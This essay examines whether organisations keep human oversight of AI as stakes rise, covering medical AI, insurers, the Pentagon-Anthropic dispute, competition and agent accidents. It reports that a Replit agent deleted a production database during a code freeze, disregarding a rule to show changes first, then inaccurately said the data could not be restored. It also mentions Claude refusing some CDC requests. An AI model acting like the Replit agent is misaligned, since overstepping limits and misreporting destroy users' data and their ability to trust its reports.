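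An IDx-DR exam also cost less than a specialist's, at $30 to $50 compared with $220, according to the American Medical Association's *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*. Clinics have had a billing code for autonomous eye exams since January 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, at first let its regional contractors set the price. Several paid $54.51, but one paid less, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology warned that the lower price could slow access in Kentucky and Ohio. By 2023 the national payment was $45.75, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*.

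### Is slow uptake a sign of caution?

Only 0.09% of nearly 5 million Americans with diabetes whose records were studied had received an AI exam for diabetic retinopathy, according to research described in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024). Use was flat, at 58 exams per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. The records come from 62 health care organisations that do not represent the whole country, and more than 80% of the AI exams took place in the South. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic can own it and seldom use it.

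The optimists could take these figures as a sign of caution about a high-stakes decision. The growth of older remote imaging services, in which a person reads the photographs, supports that view. Their use rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023. Both AI and human-read services need a camera, trained staff and space, so those needs alone can't explain why only the human-read services grew. But those services started from a very low level, and a clinic that chooses AI has to pay for the software.

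Studies of clinics mostly point to money and workflow as influences on AI adoption. *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives* found that staff at Danish general practices trusted AI-assisted screening as long as its results were valid. They worried about where to put the equipment, who would pay, and how little they knew about the screening. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 18 studies from ten countries, found that clinical efficiency was the most common theme related to health systems, though accuracy was the most common theme related to the technology itself. An executive at the manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, told the trade association AdvaMed (2026) that sustainable reimbursement is "key to scaling adoption", though she has an obvious interest in higher payments.

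Medicare records fit this explanation. Manatt found that the number of patients receiving care with an AI-specific billing code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. The most common services, those for coronary artery disease, were also the first to have billing codes. One clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic may account for part of the rise.

Payment and workflow therefore probably explain most of the slow uptake, and caution explains some of it. Uptake of newer products will help show how much each matters. The FDA cleared a rival system, EyeArt, in 2020, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Retinal Physician,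 citing the company behind the integration, reports that clinics can now order an autonomous exam within Epic's health records and get the result in under a minute. If use jumps now that ordering is easy, inconvenience was holding clinics back more than worry about diagnosis without a doctor.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022, Oxipit launched ChestLink, a system with European certification to report some chest X-rays autonomously. ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest. Oxipit estimates that the system could handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily X-ray reporting.

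Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It first runs the system on a hospital's old X-rays and compares the results with the radiologists' reports to see how many normal images the system can identify with high certainty. Before certification, ChestLink also worked under supervision for more than a year and processed over 500,000 images. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99% and says that this meant "zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot sites.

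Small differences in accuracy matter at this volume. At 99% sensitivity, the system would wrongly clear 10 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays. Sorainen, a law firm that advised Oxipit, puts sensitivity at 99.9%, which would mean one in 1,000. Neither figure comes from a source independent of Oxipit.

It is also unclear how many hospitals use ChestLink without supervision. DOTmed reported that Oxipit's chief executive expected the first fully autonomous use in early 2023. In 2025 Unilabs, a large diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's products for chest X-rays across its European network, and the imaging company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Neither deal shows how often a radiologist still looks at the images that ChestLink clears.

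### One reader or two in breast cancer screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed both. The software scored each one from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

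*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

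| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 18%. The gain in sensitivity is statistically reliable. Radiologists also had less reading to do, so reducing human review did these women no detectable harm and probably helped them.

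MASAI varied the amount of human review by how likely a mammogram was to show cancer, not by how bad an error would be. A missed cancer is just as serious in a mammogram with a score of 2 as in one with a score of 10, so in the basic inequality L stays the same and the chance of an error changes. The high stakes are reflected in the minimum level of review, since every mammogram still had at least one human reader.

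A Spanish trial, AITIC, removed that minimum. It compared two ways of reading the same mammograms from 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the software declared low-risk mammograms normal with no human reading, and radiologists read the rest twice with the software's help. The second method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to France's Institut national du cancer.

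The AI method and standard reading together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 were found only with AI and 24 only with standard reading, so the AI method found 228 and standard reading found 198. But 11 of the 24 cancers that the AI method missed were in mammograms it had classed as low-risk, which no radiologist would have seen in routine use.

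If workload means the number of readings, radiologists would have to do almost 40,000 more readings to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 per cancer. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, but that would harm the women whose cancers it missed, and they would not have made the decision.

England is collecting its own evidence before it drops one of the two people who read each mammogram. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a trial at about 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will include 660,000 women and compare the cost of using two human readers with the cost of using AI as the second reader or to sort mammograms by risk (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*). By the persistence test, this is how a careful buyer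 would behave.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further and let an AI agent take part in treatment. In January 2026 the state began a pilot with Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions. The state can relax some of its own rules for an approved company for one to three years.

A patient uploads an identity document and a selfie and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The agent asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's own telehealth service.

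The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can renew only existing prescriptions from a licensed clinician, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances such as opioids, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. These limits are tighter where the stakes are higher, but they are part of an agreement with the state, so they are not evidence of what patients or the company would have chosen on their own.

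Doctors are to check every recommendation the agent makes for the first 250 patients, and the pilot was still in this phase in August. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would therefore pass 280 to a doctor and recommend renewing the other 720. Doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations. Without the review, those 65 renewals would go to the pharmacy. Some may be harmless, because a doctor can refuse a safe renewal in order to see the patient first. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the agent had recommended, which could have made them too ready to agree. The state has begun an independent review.

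A review of 250 patients could also miss rare dangers. Even if the doctors found no harmful renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. That addresses the concern about the current phase but not the next one. Another concern is that the agent may not see the patient's full health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office weighed the benefits of requiring the record against how much information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a hurried doctor may not have the record either, and a patient who can't get an appointment may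 run out of medicine.

Doctronic's 2025 company study doesn't show how well its system renews prescriptions for long-term drugs, because the study tested advice on new complaints. The system matched clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and their treatment plans in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). IDx-DR, which can only recommend an eye appointment, first had to pass a trial against independent graders.

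Utah can relax its own rules but not federal law, so the agreement leaves open whether the FDA should regulate the agent as a medical device. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said in July that the company tries "not to get too deep into the weeds" on regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He hopes to add other routine tasks, such as ordering tests and analysing the results. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA authorised it.

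### Insurers that save money by refusing care

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money unless the patient appeals or sues, whereas a clinic gains nothing by missing a disease. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a $10,000 nursing home stay, and one patient in ten appeals and wins, in which case the insurer pays for the stay plus $1,000 in costs. A wrong refusal then costs the insurer $1,100 on average, while a correct approval costs $10,000. A reviewer who catches the error costs the insurer another $8,900, plus the reviewer's own pay. L is therefore negative in the basic inequality, and careful review of refusals never saves the insurer money, however sick the patient is.

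Two American cases concern insurers accused of acting on this incentive. In the first, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used it to override patients' doctors and refuse care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals are overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure, even if correct, would not be the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

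The court has not decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). Those claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, in which the company told members that clinicians would make the decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

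In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a filed-rate defence, over the objections in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This defence limits damages where a regulator has approved the price. In its *Minute Entry* (2026), the court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. It still had to decide whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Three years after the lawsuit began, the threat of damages was still uncertain, so it probably gave other insurers little reason to spend more on review.

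The second case is Cigna's PxDx, a system that compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna covers for it. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Five minutes per claim would have taken them about 25,000 hours instead of 100. Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that the reviews don't stop anyone from getting care because they come after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for that treatment if Cigna refused the claim.

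If ProPublica's figures are right, a human approved every refusal at Cigna, but only nominally. A better interface or training on automation bias would not fix that, because the reviewers worked for the company that saved money when they refused claims. Insurers also refused claims before they had such software, so neither case shows that automation increased wrongful refusals, though it does let insurers refuse claims with much less work.

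UnitedHealth's plan documents suggest that members want to hear that a clinician decides, but members can't easily check whether one did. The FDA made the manufacturer of a diagnostic system prove its accuracy before selling it, whereas most of the checking of claims decisions falls to patients, who have to appeal while they are ill. California's law moves some of that burden back to the insurer by requiring a clinician to make the refusals, but it doesn't ensure that the clinician spends more than 1.2 seconds on each.

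## Infrastructure operators and defence ministries as buyers

A mistake by a power company or an army can harm thousands of people at once, while a wrongly refused insurance claim usually harms one patient. Most of those thousands had no say in whether the company or army used AI. If buyers keep tighter control when the stakes are higher, infrastructure operators and defence ministries should be among the strictest.

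### AI in power stations, waterworks and factories

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the flow of water through a treatment plant. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with partners from five other countries, published guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery:

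| Where the AI runs | Example | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers beside the machinery | Balancing loads, keeping a process in a safe state | Acts, in some modern controllers |
| Control system for one process | Detecting early signs of a fault | Alerts operators |
| Systems for the whole site | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance | Makes recommendations |
| Business network | Analysing plant data, improving workflows | Mostly advises, but can act in cyber defence |

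The AI systems that act closest to the machinery are small predictive models trained in advance. Large language models, the technology behind most AI agents, typically run on the business network and may use data copied from the plant.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If an AI system only advises, its recommendations should go through the plant's existing procedure for changes, so an engineer would still have to approve a new pump, for example. If the system changes how equipment runs, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, checks against other sensors, and points at which a person has to intervene. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the plant should also be able to return to ordinary automation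 or manual control.

Some of this advice could loosen as AI improves, because it is partly a response to language models making things up. Other reasons for it would remain, such as the risk that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

The agencies also worry that false alarms can wear out the people overseeing the system. Suppose 10 of a plant's 1,000 machines are about to fail, and an AI system detects nine of them but also raises false alarms for 5% of the 990 healthy machines. Operators then get about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false, and may stop taking them seriously.

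This guidance supports the optimists' view of what careful experts recommend, but it is weak evidence of what operators do. It is voluntary, its list of uses mixes established and potential ones, and it names no plant that follows it. Its detailed business case, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. The oil company BP and several security suppliers contributed, so the advice probably isn't wildly impractical.

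Infrastructure operators have strong reasons to be cautious, because a bad command can wreck their own equipment. But customers can lose far more from a blackout than the company does, so an operator that guards carefully against its own losses may still review an agent's commands less than the public needs, like the lender that skips review of refused loans.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

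Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument about market forces. A defence ministry doesn't lose customers when it makes a mistake, although its own troops may die. The main US rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

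The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the three kinds of weapon that the directive distinguishes:

| Kind of weapon | Position of the person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or group of targets |
| Operator-supervised | On the loop | Monitors the weapon and can stop an attack |
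| Autonomous | Out of the loop | Decides to use the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets alone |

A commander can exercise "human judgment" without approving each attack. For example, a commander could study an area, conclude that only enemy vehicles are there, and launch a weapon that finds and destroys them without further approval. This is closer to BNY's approval of an agent before release than to approval of each payment. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

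Much of the control therefore comes before the weapon is used. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, says that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions and that its users must follow the law of war.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the directive's wording ambiguous. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a ship may have seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning an air strike may have hours to check the target. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the Pentagon could greatly reduce human involvement without changing the phrase. The phrase has also been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2023), an American think tank.

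The Department of Defense directive doesn't cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. Software that analyses intelligence and suggests targets could therefore fall outside it, even if officers accept nearly every suggestion. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem with credit scores that lenders almost always followed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses a wider definition that would treat a whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

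On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order sought to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, although annual reviews could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

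### What the Pentagon and Anthropic asked for

By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

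In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar clause mandatory for the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic did not argue that a person must always approve an attack, and Amodei said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values and thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do.

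Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic prohibited (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to the court, Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The supplier, rather than a commander, would then have approved the action. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

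Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the restrictions worked only if the Pentagon kept its promise.

### The blacklisting and two court rulings

Anthropic refused to give way before Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. That day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

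The California court struck down one of them on 27 August. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had broken the law on supply chain risks. It also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

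A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

The California court had found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Both courts could be right on this point, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at its developer intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

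On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

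### Less human control, or control by the Pentagon?

The dispute could mean that the Pentagon wants less human control over AI. It gave up a model that Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept a ban on using it for lethal autonomous warfare. Trump later ordered faster deployment of autonomous weapons. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*), and two months later the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for it in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

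Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon wants to choose the level of human control itself. A lender might reject a contract that lets its software supplier veto loans and still have an underwriter check every loan. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that officials accountable to the public, not companies, should set the terms of war. The Pentagon also had its own controls. It tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the weapons directive applied throughout the negotiations. The military said people made the final decisions when it used advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

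The second explanation fits the Pentagon's stated position better, because the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses and denied wanting autonomous weapons. But the directive allows such weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it. The contract would have set a limit that the Pentagon could not lift alone. The Pentagon refused that limit and so kept the option of reducing human control later, whether or not it planned to. That is a poor sign for the persistence test, though a buyer might also refuse such a limit to avoid setting a precedent for other suppliers.

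Views also differ within the Pentagon. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Pentagon's Battlefield AI Dispute Pits Hegseth Against Military Commanders on Human Control* (2026), which summarises an Associated Press report, describes a public split between Hegseth and senior commanders over how much human control AI needs in lethal operations. Commanders may be more cautious because they answer for what happens to their troops.

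In this dispute the seller wanted tighter limits than the buyer would accept, which is the opposite of what the optimists expect. But it is one dispute with one ministry, and contract terms are better evidence of what a buyer asks for than of what it does. Claude's use in the military is much harder to study than its use by programmers, because Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or the risk score that the military version of Claude gives each one. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports indicate that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports don't establish who checked its output. As of April, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon used any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

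Congress will probably get better information than the public. If the Pentagon changes the directive, the law requires it to explain the change to the defence committees within 30 days. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

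## What competition and accidents do to caution

Most organisations that buy AI agents, unlike defence ministries, can lose customers to a less careful rival. They can also have an accident that makes them more careful. Either could change how closely a buyer supervises its agents, even if the agents and the law stay the same.

In the game with two competing lenders, both skipped a review that would have saved them money. But the game's profits were assumed, so only data from real markets can show how strong the competitive pressure is. Economists have measured it in car inspection and mortgage lending, two businesses that have to turn some customers away.

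### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private garages and other test sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the test fee, so garages couldn't compete on price. A regular customer's repairs were worth far more to a garage than the fee, and drivers who failed a test were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Garages therefore had a reason to pass cars that should have failed, which saved drivers a repair bill but exposed other people to the exhaust.

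Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage and neighbourhood. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, which means roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The effect was larger where cheating was easier or customers were more likely to leave.

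| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996–2000, easier to pass by cheating | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |

The comparison between older and newer cars is the best evidence that garages were cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Garages with more rivals had higher pass rates for older cars but not for newer ones. If they had simply served cleaner cars, their pass rates should have been higher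 for both. Police departments, universities and other organisations that tested only their own vehicles were no more lenient when they had more neighbours.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the "race to the bottom", but their figures support this only in the most crowded areas. Without rivals, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established garage's. A new garage would need five rivals within 0.2 miles to be the more lenient, and only about 6% of garages had that many.

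Competition loosened these checks even though the law required them and New York enforced it, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. But competition was probably not the main cause of cheating. Earlier studies of an older emissions test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed, far more than one extra rival could explain. Leniency may also have been unusually important because the price was fixed, which left garages few other ways to win customers.

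### Mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis

The evidence from mortgages is less precise, but the stakes were much higher. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) analysed more than 50 million loan applications made in 387 American metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They separated prime lenders from subprime lenders, which specialise in riskier borrowers and refused about half their applicants.

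A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of competing lenders (about 65%) was associated with a subprime refusal rate about 3 percentage points lower. Competition was not reliably linked to refusals among prime lenders. Established subprime lenders also refused fewer people when newcomers took a larger share of applications in their area. The newcomers could borrow at slightly lower rates (2.7% versus 2.9%), which Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think forced local lenders to lower their standards.

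They argue that the two markets differ because prime borrowers have credit histories that every lender can see, while subprime borrowers are harder to judge. A lender that screens subprime borrowers carefully may lose business to one that doesn't, and the losses from careless screening appear only later. Refusal rates were also lower where lenders sold more of their loans within a year, which passed much of the risk of default to someone else.

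Dell'Ariccia and colleagues warn against treating these links as causal. They used outside influences, such as migration between cities, to check the effects of loan demand and house prices, but had no similar check for the number of competitors. The journal version, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012), puts more emphasis on growing demand for credit. It found that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

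Lenders probably refused fewer people at least partly because they had become less careful, since borrowers later fell behind on payments more often in the areas where applications had grown fastest and refusals had fallen most. But a lower refusal rate doesn't always mean less caution, because some of the people lenders used to refuse would have repaid.

Software already assessed most mortgage applications by then, so a lender could relax its standards by changing a rule, without asking an underwriter to approve anything. A company using AI agents could do the same. If a lender raises its agent's approval threshold from $10,000 to $100,000, it can still truthfully say that a person reviews every case the agent refers.

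### When competition makes firms more careful

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, however, describes a study that found that competition deters corporate misconduct. Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates, and they more often tied executives' pay to environmental and social goals.

These results can all be true, because customers don't always want the same thing. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and many subprime borrowers wanted a loan they might not be able to repay. A bank's customers also want different things from its AI agent. A mortgage applicant wants a quick yes and won't mind if nobody checked the application, while a customer with savings there wants the bank to check every large transfer out of the account. Competition should therefore weaken the review of loan approvals more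 than the review of transfers, which it might even strengthen.

The method used to study the New York garages would also work for AI agents. Researchers could follow similar lenders that use the same AI model, and compare how often people review loan approvals and transfers before and after a faster competitor enters some of their markets. Because the model stays the same, a fall in review would be hard to attribute to better agents. The older studies establish that competition can make checks less strict, but they can't show how much it reduces human control of AI agents.

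### Replit and the deleted database

Accidents are the main reason to expect control to tighten. In one of the best-known cases, in July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, which sells coding tools, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held the live data the application relied on, and the agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (reported by Tom's Hardware).

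Lemkin had tried to keep control. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent had a standing rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The rule was meant to let him approve each action, but it was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. After deleting the data, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did.

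Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, so that an agent working on new code could not reach the live data. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but not make them.

The accident led to tighter control, but mainly through limits on the agent. Only the planning mode gives the user more say, and the user has to choose it. The seller, Replit, made the changes, although the buyer had suffered the damage. Replit had good reason to act, because Lemkin had publicly asked how anyone could use its product for live systems. A less prominent customer might have had less influence.

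Replit announced the changes within days, too soon to show whether they would last. The separation of databases has a good chance of lasting, though, because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes. GeekWire reported in February 2026 that AWS had rejected an earlier Financial Times report that its AI tools had caused at least two outages.

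In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. In one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to discuss what had gone wrong. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) set out the competing accounts, and Amazon published its own.

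| | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "GenAI-assisted changes" were one factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | Only one recent incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |
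| Other changes | "Controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site | Updated internal guidance |

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, and someone had deleted the reference to AI from the later one. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims. Both accounts of the sign-off rule could be accurate if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to play down their part in the outages and any need for extra supervision.

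By Amazon's account, a person was already in control when the AI-related incident happened. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer would have helped only if that person knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which is a reason to limit how much any one change can affect.

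Amazon tightened some controls, according to an internal plan reported by Business Insider. NDTV, drawing on that report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems that required engineers to document changes before deploying them. This fits what the optimists expect, since Amazon loses sales within minutes when its site fails, and it added the most checks to the systems whose failure would cost it the most.

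But the reset was meant to be temporary, and if it began in March, it would have ended in June. That month Eric Brandwine, an Amazon security executive, argued that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because people are inconsistent, according to The Next Web. His view fits the experiments on approval fatigue and suggests that Amazon is more likely to keep automated checks than extra signatures.

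Pressure to use AI continued after the outages. A memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) told engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible or "risk being left behind". The memo acknowledges that some teams have measured progress by their engineers' AI use or number of code changes, and warns that such measures could do harm if they became targets. An engineer whose manager counts code changes has a reason to spend less time reviewing each one.

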